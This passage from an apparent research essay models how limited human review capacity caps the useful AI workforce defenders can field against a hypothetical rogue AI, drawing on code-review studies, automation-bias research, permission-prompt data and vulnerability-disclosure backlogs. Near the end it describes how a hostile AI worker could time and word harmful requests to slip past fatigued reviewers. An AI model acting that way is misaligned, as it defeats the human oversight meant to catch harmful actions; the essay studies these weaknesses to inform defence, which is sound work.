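| 2,000 reviewers on duty | 14 | 28,000 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 50,000 reviewers on duty | 14 | 700,000 | 35 to 1 |
| Ten times the compute | 14 | 140,000 | 7 to 1 |
| Ten times the compute and one request every ten hours | 140 | 1,400,000 | 70 to 1 |

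Ten times the compute matters only when workers request approval so rarely that the reviewers could direct more than a million of them. In this example, that point comes at about one request per worker every seven hours, if reviewing the longer work still takes three minutes.

### How many AI workers the world's compute could run

A million AI workers is modest by published estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about seven million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do (*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*). The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million.

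The range is wide because there is no agreed way to convert an AI system's output into a number of human workers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 model processed about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A person thinking at a normal speed processes the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in a working day. By that measure, GPT-5's output equals that of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens on software tasks that would take a person an eight-hour day, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million people. The estimate of seven million combines the two methods. An older method, which divides available compute by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

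The calculation assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 processors for running models. The world had the equivalent of more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If all of them did the same work as OpenAI's, they would supply about 220 million digital workers, though this figure is at least as uncertain as the estimate for OpenAI.

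A digital worker in this sense is one person's daily output. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, instead count running instances, which makes their figure easier to compare with *N*. They projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of the memory chips that limit AI processor production, estimated how many processors those chips would supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each processor could run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running today's most capable models. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

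Li and Bye equate the first range to the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, because the agents run day and night. The same factor of 4.2 therefore multiplies both the number of reviewers an organisation must employ and the number of employees each AI worker can match.

At 14 workers per reviewer, 33 million agents would need 2.4 million reviewers on duty, or about ten million employed in shifts. The upper figure of 171 million agents would need about 51 million employed reviewers, about half of the roughly 100 million knowledge workers that Li and Bye give for the United States. Legitimate actors would never put all this hardware into defence, since companies are buying it to earn money, but the example's million workers would use only 0.6% to 3% of it.

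AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, also gives a figure of about a million. It projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. If each copy needed approval at the same points in its work as an AI worker that runs at human speed and asks once an hour, it would send 50 requests an hour. At three minutes per review, each copy would keep three or four reviewers busy.

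The gap between compute and reviewers is also likely to grow. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the rogue AI's workforce in the example also grows 4.6-fold, the nominal advantage stays at 50 to 1. But the rogue AI then has 92,000 workers, while 10,000 reviewers can still direct only 140,000, so the effective advantage falls to 1.5 to 1 within a year. The rogue AI reaches parity about three months later, even though its share of the world's compute never rises above 2%.

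The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. Nvidia's move from its H200 to its GB300 processor raised each processor's estimated capacity to run agents eightfold, but the next generation should raise it only about 2.2-fold. Slower growth would delay parity in the example, but only more reviewers or a higher fan-out would prevent it.

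### Work that needs no approval

The formula undervalues AI workers without a reviewer by counting them as worth nothing. Legitimate actors keep their full 50 to 1 advantage in work that needs no approval, such as searching their own code for flaws or rehearsing attacks on a copy of the network.

However, finding a flaw makes a network safer only once somebody fixes it. Suppose that all million workers search for flaws and write repairs, and that each finishes one repair every ten hours, for a total of 100,000 repairs an hour. Changes to live software need more careful review than routine requests, so suppose that each repair takes half an hour to review. At 70% utilisation, 10,000 reviewers can approve 14,000 repairs an hour, so the backlog grows by 86,000 every hour.

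A workforce of 140,000 would have produced all the repairs that the reviewers could approve. Nobody had to approve the searching, but each reviewer can still approve the repairs from only 14 workers: k = 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 14. The limit on approved work therefore also limits how much of the ungated searching can lead to installed repairs.

The extra searching still has some value, because reviewers with 100,000 repairs to choose from each hour can approve the 14,000 most urgent instead of the first to arrive. If a few flaws account for most of the danger, this could reduce the danger far more than the number of installed repairs suggests. The AI workers can also rank the repairs, as long as the reviewers trust the ranking. But a growing list of known, unrepaired flaws would be very useful to a rogue AI that stole it.

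Ungated work keeps its full value when a large amount of it leads to only a few decisions. For example, half a million AI workers might spend a week tracing a rogue AI through network records and produce one address and one request to disconnect it, which would add little to the reviewers' load. Writing repairs, however, requires more approvals with every additional hour of work.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides good evidence on how much of a gain in early work reaches the end of a software production chain. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared what happened next. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer,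 and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level after adoption, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching products. In their model, even unlimited automation of the early stages raises final output by only a finite amount, as in the example of the repair queue.

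Review probably explains only part of these drops. AI tools can write long-winded code, so 17 times as many lines does not necessarily mean 17 times as much work. Developers also time releases for reasons unrelated to how fast they can check code. The drop from commits to releases is much smaller than the drop from lines to commits, but it is still considerable and is better evidence of a bottleneck.

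### Spending spare compute on quality

If reviewers can approve only a limited number of proposals, legitimate actors can use their spare compute to improve each one. In the example, they could run about seven AI workers for every one that the reviewers can direct. All seven could attempt the same task, test one another's answers and send the reviewer only the best answer.

Suppose that an AI worker gets a task right half the time, that its attempts are independent, and that an automatic test can pick out a right answer if there is one. Making seven attempts instead of one then raises the chance that the reviewer receives a correct proposal from 50% to 1 − 0.5^7, or about 99%. The gain shrinks with each extra attempt, from 25 percentage points for the second to less than one for the seventh.

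The benefit depends heavily on how hard the task is. The next table counts only correct actions. It assumes that the rogue AI's workers are equally able and that each attempts a different task once, since the rogue AI has no idle workers.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that at least one of seven is right | Effective advantage in correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 7.8 to 1 |
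| 50% | 99% | 14 to 1 |
| 10% | 52% | 37 to 1 |

For easy tasks the spare compute adds almost nothing, because the proposals were already good. For hard tasks it recovers most of the lost advantage, but only if an automated test can identify the right answer. Bun's developers had such a test for their rewrite, but a defender deciding whether to shut down a hospital's network probably doesn't. Copies of the same AI system also tend to make the same mistakes, so the table overstates the benefit of seven attempts.

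In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam argues that the returns to running AI agents in parallel fall off very quickly on hard problems. Adding agents lets a group get through many separate problems faster, but does much less to help it solve harder ones. In one of several patterns of diminishing returns he describes, output grows as the input raised to some power below one. With a power of 0.5, seven times the compute would yield 2.6 times the output, and with a power of 0.1 it would yield only 1.2 times. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams of agents points to returns weaker than either.

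Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Experiments need their own computers and planning, so the comparison does not isolate the value of extra agents. He says there is less experimental data than he would like. Other researchers make much more hopeful assumptions. Naam notes that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that software improves about 2.6 times as fast when research labour doubles.

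A counterexample is OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it simultaneously during an 88-hour run, which is up to 880,000 hours of AI labour for one result. Even if mathematicians spent 1,000 hours checking the proof, each hour of review would cover hundreds of hours of AI work. A defender with a few very hard problems could use a great deal of compute this way, but would gain little if its main difficulty were making thousands of routine decisions.

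### Humans and AI as partial substitutes

The hard limit assumes that no amount of AI labour can make up for a missing reviewer. Economists often use a more flexible assumption, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [w L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is output, *L* is AI labour and *H* is human labour, each as a multiple of its starting amount. The weight *w* is the importance of AI labour at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily an organisation replaces one kind of labour with the other when their relative cost changes. The two are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce people, and complements when σ is below 1, so the scarce kind limits output.

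With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and the function simplifies to Y = 2/(1/L + 1/H). If human labour stays at 1, ten times the AI labour yields 20/11, or 1.82 times the output. A hundred times the AI labour yields 1.98 times, and no amount can more than double output. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the same values to illustrate strong complementarity.

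The table uses other elasticities, again with equal weights. The last column starts with the example's 140,000 directed workers and adds the 860,000 spare ones without adding reviewers.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the AI labour | With 100 times | Ceiling | Advantage if all 1,000,000 work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard limit) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 8.8 to 1 |
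| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 12 to 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None | 19 to 1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None | 24 to 1 |

The hard limit is the extreme case in which AI labour cannot replace any human labour. Partial substitution always improves on 7 to 1, but when the elasticity of substitution is below 1, there is still a ceiling that more compute cannot raise.

The weights matter as much as the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling is 1/(1 − w), where 1 − w is the weight on human labour. If that weight is a tenth rather than a half, output can rise tenfold instead of twofold, and the million workers would give an advantage of about 31 to 1. An organisation that needs people for only a small part of its work can therefore gain a great deal from AI labour, even if nothing can replace them in that part.

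The most relevant measurement of the elasticity comes from Demirer and colleagues, who fitted a model of this kind to the shrinking gains between writing code and releasing it. They estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of each stage and the human effort in the next. An elasticity this low makes human effort close to a hard limit on output. With equal weights, ten times the AI labour would achieve nearly all of the maximum possible gain of 26%.

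Demirer and colleagues' estimate may not hold elsewhere. They caution that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, and their data leave out software that companies use internally. The human effort they measure also includes much more than approval. The study covers 2022 to 2026, when developers were still adopting the tools, and companies that reorganise around AI may find it easier to do without people at some stages. They say the constraint could loosen if AI tools write code that needs less review or take over later stages.

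Estimates of a related elasticity can depend heavily on how compute is measured. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can replace the compute used for experiments. Measuring compute directly gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. Measuring it by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that it could support gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the paper's model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make extra labour useless without more experiments.

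Both results come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Neither figure belongs in the example, because they did not study whether AI workers can replace reviewers. But if such a small change in definition can move an estimate from strong substitutes to strong complements, Demirer and colleagues' 0.25 needs to be confirmed with other methods and in other industries.

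Most other economic work on AI assumes a value for the elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, set the elasticity between tasks below 1, so growth is limited by the tasks that machines do badly. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses an elasticity of 2 between AI and labour in its main calculations. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States but notes that they are for ordinary capital such as machinery. The choice has large consequences. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and AI companies' very high ones to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks from tasks that machines do badly.

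Bottlenecks may also affect attackers and defenders differently. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. His examples are an AI that helps someone hack the financial system or a virology lab. To stay open, a bank needs its payment software, staff and repairs all to work, while an attacker may need to break only one of them. If so, a 7 to 1 lead in usable AI workers gives legitimate actors less of an advantage than the ratio suggests, and they could lose ground well before the rogue AI had 140,000 workers.

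## What happens to review when AI output outgrows it

The formula for effective advantage counts any AI labour beyond review capacity as unused. In practice, an organisation can use the surplus by approving it with less checking or none. The best evidence comes from software companies, where AI tools already produce more than reviewers can read. A colleague normally reads each pull request (a submitted change) before anyone merges it into the main code, and the review records who read it and what they wrote.

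### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study uses company records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI tools and how much.

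The developers who adopted AI first were already far more productive than their coworkers, so comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and it is staggered because developers started using AI at different times. The main estimates used the 564 developers active in at least three months, including 113 who, according to the logs, never used the tools.

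Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate attributes a smaller gain of about 46% to AI, most of which built up as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with time.

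The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, and about a third of the supposed non-users had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with large budgets and a lot of new code. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

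It is much clearer that reviewers had more to read. The table shows how review changed as AI-written pull requests grew to about 90% of the total.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, as a multiple of early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, as a multiple | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer, as a multiple | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
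| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of reviewers at the company grew by about half. Total output tripled while output per developer doubled, which implies that the number of active developers also grew by about half. In the past, that many new reviewers would have been enough, but with AI each developer produced twice as much for others to review.

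For every 100 pull requests before the expansion, there were 310 after it. The percentages imply that human reviewers commented on about 39 of the 100 and 65 of the 310. This 1.7-fold increase is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

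Each person thus did a roughly fixed amount of careful review, much as the formula for review capacity assumes. But the company did not limit its output to what they could review carefully. A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, since there is little to say about a sound change. But reviewers probably did not read twice as many such changes with the same care.

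Waiting times fit the same explanation. Before the expansion, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because fewer changes went through careful review, even though careful review was still slower than before.

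These review figures are trends at one company, not results from the staggered comparison, so they cannot prove that AI caused each change. The growth in AI-written code extends well beyond that company, though. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that a GitHub search found 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. The count does not show how many of those commits a human read.

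### What a flat revert rate can show

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests, though one might expect them to have risen if the missing human reviews had mattered. Compared with other pull requests, AI-written ones were also no more likely to be followed by a bug fix rather than a new feature from the same author. He et al. read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

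It is reasonable evidence for that limited claim, because faults that crash a product for paying customers tend to be found quickly, and a large increase in them should have produced more reverts. The automated reviewers may have caught what humans used to catch, or the human reviewers may never have caught many faults, in which case the company lost little when they stopped looking. The revert rate cannot show which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications for anyone who relies on human approval for safety.

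A revert also happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and undoes that change rather than patching it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues had no data on whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Reverts also miss code that has become harder to maintain and security holes that no attacker has used yet.

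Rare harmful changes would barely affect the revert rate. Suppose one proposed change in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers stop 90% of the harmful ones. About 0.01% of merged changes are then harmful. If reviewers stop only 50%, the share rises to about 0.05%. Five times as many harmful changes would get through, but the company's revert rate would rise by only 0.04 percentage points, even if it later reverted all of them. An AI worker that meant to do damage would presumably also choose changes that nobody was likely to revert.

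A broader 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found that organisations using more AI delivered software faster but less stably (cited in *Beyond Code Generation*, 2026). The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the instability. Even so, it suggests that one company's flat revert rate is a weak basis for confidence about other companies.

### Whether review explains the gap between code and releases

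A shortage of reviewers may also help to explain the shrinking gains between code and releases that Demirer and colleagues found. Their economic model includes review. Where an AI tool does the work of a stage and a human checks it, the useful output of the stage is:

useful output = min(a, φh)

Here *a* is the quantity of AI output (not the request rate), *h* is the time humans spend reviewing it, and φ is the amount of AI output an hour of review can cover. In this model, unreviewed AI output is worth nothing. Yet the company that He and colleagues studied merged most of its pull requests while almost a third received no human review. The model describes organisations that follow an approval rule, which this company did less and less.

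Demirer and colleagues' May 2026 figures can test how much of the gap a shortage of reviewers could explain. They show the gains from each of two kinds of tool 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted it.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% |
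| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

A colleague's review begins only after a developer has opened a pull request. With autocomplete, nearly all of the gap between the growth in code and the growth in releases arose before that point, and releases rose about as much as pull requests. With agents, the amount of code grew 8.4-fold, pull requests 1.65-fold and releases 1.2-fold. A shortage of colleagues to review the work could explain at most the drop from 1.65 to 1.2.

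Developers also check AI-written code themselves before they open a pull request, so human attention may account for some of the earlier and larger drop. Long-winded code may also account for some of it.

The combined figures for all three kinds of tool overstate the last drop, from pull requests to releases. Pull requests rise 2.5-fold and releases 1.3-fold, but the first figure includes pull requests from agents that work alone, which cannot publish releases. Excluding those agents, pull requests rise about 1.8-fold and releases still rise 1.3-fold.

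Review is also only one of the steps between a pull request and a release. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer and colleagues point out that developers must still test and polish a product and adapt it to what customers want. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* adds product decisions, design reviews, legal compliance and infrastructure. Some of these are forms of approval, but hiring more people to read code would not speed them up.

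Projects also differ greatly in how much they put into a release. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Microsoft's code editor VS Code averaged 421 commits per release over a year, while several AI coding tools averaged between 7 and 14. A project that publishes on a fixed schedule could double the contents of each release, so finished work can grow while the number of releases stays flat.

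Demirer and colleagues found another gap that a shortage of reviewers cannot explain. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps during their first three months has not. Those apps had already passed whatever review they were going to get, so either many were poor or customers had not found them. A shortage of reviewers is probably one cause of the gap between code and finished software, but the evidence does not show that it is the only cause, or even the largest.

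### Why reviewers approve bad requests

A reviewer who looks at every request may still approve harmful ones. Psychologists have studied several reasons for this, all of which apply to people who supervise AI workers.

Automation bias, which contributed to the clinicians' errors in reading knee scans, also appears in simpler tasks. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, those students missed it much more often than students who had no aid. A reviewer may similarly miss a problem in a request that an AI worker has labelled "low risk".

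People also lose vigilance when they watch for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They did noticeably worse after the first half hour. The double steps were no harder to see than before, so the decline came from prolonged watching.

People miss rare things more often, even when they haven't been watching for long, because they learn to expect nothing and stop searching too soon. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 by having volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

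Reviewers of AI workers may see harmful requests far less often than that. In the earlier example, each of 10,000 reviewers handles 14 requests an hour. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer will see one about every 71 hours of work, or nearly two working weeks.

These laboratory tasks were much simpler than judging a firewall rule, but a recent experiment used real permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

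An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it had let through, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to a team of trained reviewers. Anthropic published it to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were working on unfamiliar code in a test environment, where a bad command would have had no consequences for them. Some of the decline during a session may also come from a change in which testers were being measured, because people who approve everything without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. A security engineer answerable for a live network should do better. But the bad commands in the test were meant to be obvious, and harmful requests from a capable AI worker might not be.

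### What approval rates reveal

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier figure of 93%. Approval rates this high might mean that hardly anyone is reading the prompts.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether reviewers catch harmful requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the original default settings asked for permission before every file write and every shell command (an instruction typed directly to the computer). Most of these were probably harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. A reviewer who approves 97% rejects 30 requests in every 1,000, but may still miss most of the harmful ones. The experiment is more informative than the 97% because measuring the catch rate requires requests that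 the tester already knows to be harmful.

Users respond differently to plans than to permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but people do seem to read the plans. They may pay more attention because plans come up less often and affect more of the work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem with frequent prompts "approval fatigue". Many users respond by switching the prompts off. About 62% have at some point either turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off.

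A February 2026 study by Anthropic, reported by The Decoder, found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between their messages), compared with about 5% for new users.

Many experienced users seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in. That may be a sensible use of their time, and it is still a form of oversight. Some of the change may also have little to do with trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study, notes that users may just be changing a default that never suited them. Whatever the reason, a company with a formal approval rule could find that its most experienced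 staff had largely stopped following it.

### How many harmful requests get through

The number of harmful requests that reviewers approve in an hour depends on the number of requests, the share that are harmful (*p*) and the catch rate (*d*):

harmful approvals per hour = requests per hour × p × (1 − d)

In the example, 140,000 AI workers each make one request an hour. If one in 1,000 requests is harmful, reviewers receive 140 harmful requests an hour. They approve 14 of these if they catch 90%, and 70 if they catch 50%. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, they would approve 121.

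The example assumes that one request in 1,000 is harmful, but the true share could be much lower. The monitor on Anthropic's internal platform blocked about one action in 47,000. If that were also the share of harmful requests, reviewers in the example would receive about three harmful requests an hour. If they caught half, they would approve one or two. Approving even one an hour could be serious if it gave a rogue AI control of a server.

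The calculation also assumes that harmful requests arrive at random. That is reasonable for mistakes, but an AI worker acting against its operators could time and word its requests to avoid notice. It might wait until a reviewer had approved 50 routine requests in a row, or describe a dangerous change in the same words as the safe ones before it. The catch rate for such requests could be well below the average.

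A team can nominally exceed its review capacity by checking less. Halving the review time doubles the number of AI workers each reviewer can direct. The next table shows the effect of checking less for the same 10,000 reviewers at 70% utilisation, again with one harmful request in 1,000. The first two catch rates are assumptions about how accuracy might fall as reviewers hurry, and the third comes from Anthropic's experiment.

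| Time per review | AI workers per reviewer | AI workers in use | Effective advantage | Catch rate | Harmful requests approved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 14 | 140,000 | 7 to 1 | 90% | 14 |
| 90 seconds | 28 | 280,000 | 14 to 1 | 50% | 140 |
| 25 seconds | 101 | 1,000,000 | 50 to 1 | 13.6% | 864 |

At 25 seconds per review, legitimate actors recover their entire compute advantage without hiring anyone, and every action still has a human approval on record. But they also approve about 60 times as many harmful requests as before, partly because there are seven times as many requests and partly because reviewers miss more of them. Management would see the number of AI workers rise and the queue disappear, but it would not see the harmful approvals unless it mixed known bad requests in with the real ones and counted how many its reviewers stopped.

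## Where human decisions hold up cyber defence

A software company that runs short of reviewers can merge code that nobody has read, as the company in He and colleagues' study often did. People who defend computer networks have less freedom because different organisations make the decisions they need. Whoever finds a flaw in a program usually has to rely on its developer to fix it, and the developer usually can't make users install the new version.

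Someone has to confirm that a suspected vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) is real and report it to the maintainers, who look after the program's code. The maintainers write or accept a patch (a fix), and each organisation that uses the program decides when to install it. If an attacker gets in first, the victim has to decide whether to cut off the infected machine, and a court may have to decide whether to seize the attacker's servers.

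### Confirming a flaw

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) described a security team of seven experienced maintainers that handled three or four reports a week. Someone usually replied within an hour, but deciding whether a report described a real vulnerability then took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several team members.

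Maintainers have to decide whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability, because the answer depends on what they have promised the program's users. In May 2026 curl received the results of a scan by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. According to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026), the scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's team agreed with one. Three of the others were limits that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

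AI has made some reports quicker to check. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, is quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) as saying that an engineer can verify a report right away when it includes a working attack. But Stenberg wrote in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing each report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. A maintainer can dismiss nonsense quickly but has to investigate a plausible claim.

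### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April, is the best 2026 example of AI finding flaws faster than people can process them. It gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview before any public release, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that these partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

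Anthropic also scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for those scans, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the figures for May.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by AI (candidates) | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
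| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review (included above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Between the two dates, its models added about 91 candidates a day, while six outside firms together reviewed about 27. The number of candidates that no outside firm had reviewed rose from 21,119 to 31,590. At 27 a day, the firms would need more than three years to review them, even if the models found nothing new.

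The outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. They have confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, so the unreviewed ones probably include many real bugs. The AI's severity ratings are less likely to be right. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real, but agreed with the rating for only 62%.

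The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 reviewed flaws had reached maintainers. Anthropic says that limited capacity has delayed many reports. The gap of more than 4,000 overstates the backlog, however, because according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed total includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic removed many duplicates from the reported total in November.

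Outside observers doubt some of these figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the small number of patches weird and criticised Anthropic for releasing so little detail. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained 15 fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's models found almost 12,000 more candidate flaws.

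The ledger probably undercounts fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Both companies also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells the AI that finds the flaws, and a shortage of human reviewers is a flattering explanation for its few fixes. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities. But whether the true number is 217 or 629, fixes are less than 2% of the candidates.

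Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches in May. Many maintainers were still within the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the system for handling vulnerabilities was already overloaded. The first reason should have mattered less by November, but the share of reported flaws known to be patched had risen only from 6% to 12%.

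### Telling the maintainers

Sending a vulnerability report takes seconds, so the pace of disclosure depends on how many reports maintainers can handle. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to seeking agreement on a sustainable pace before it sends a project large numbers of findings. Some maintainers have asked the company to slow down because they need more time to design patches.

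Curl has changed its rules twice in 2026 to cope with the load. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) reports that curl ended its cash rewards for vulnerability reports in January. Seven reports had arrived within 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability. Stenberg hoped that ending the rewards would discourage poorly researched, AI-written claims.

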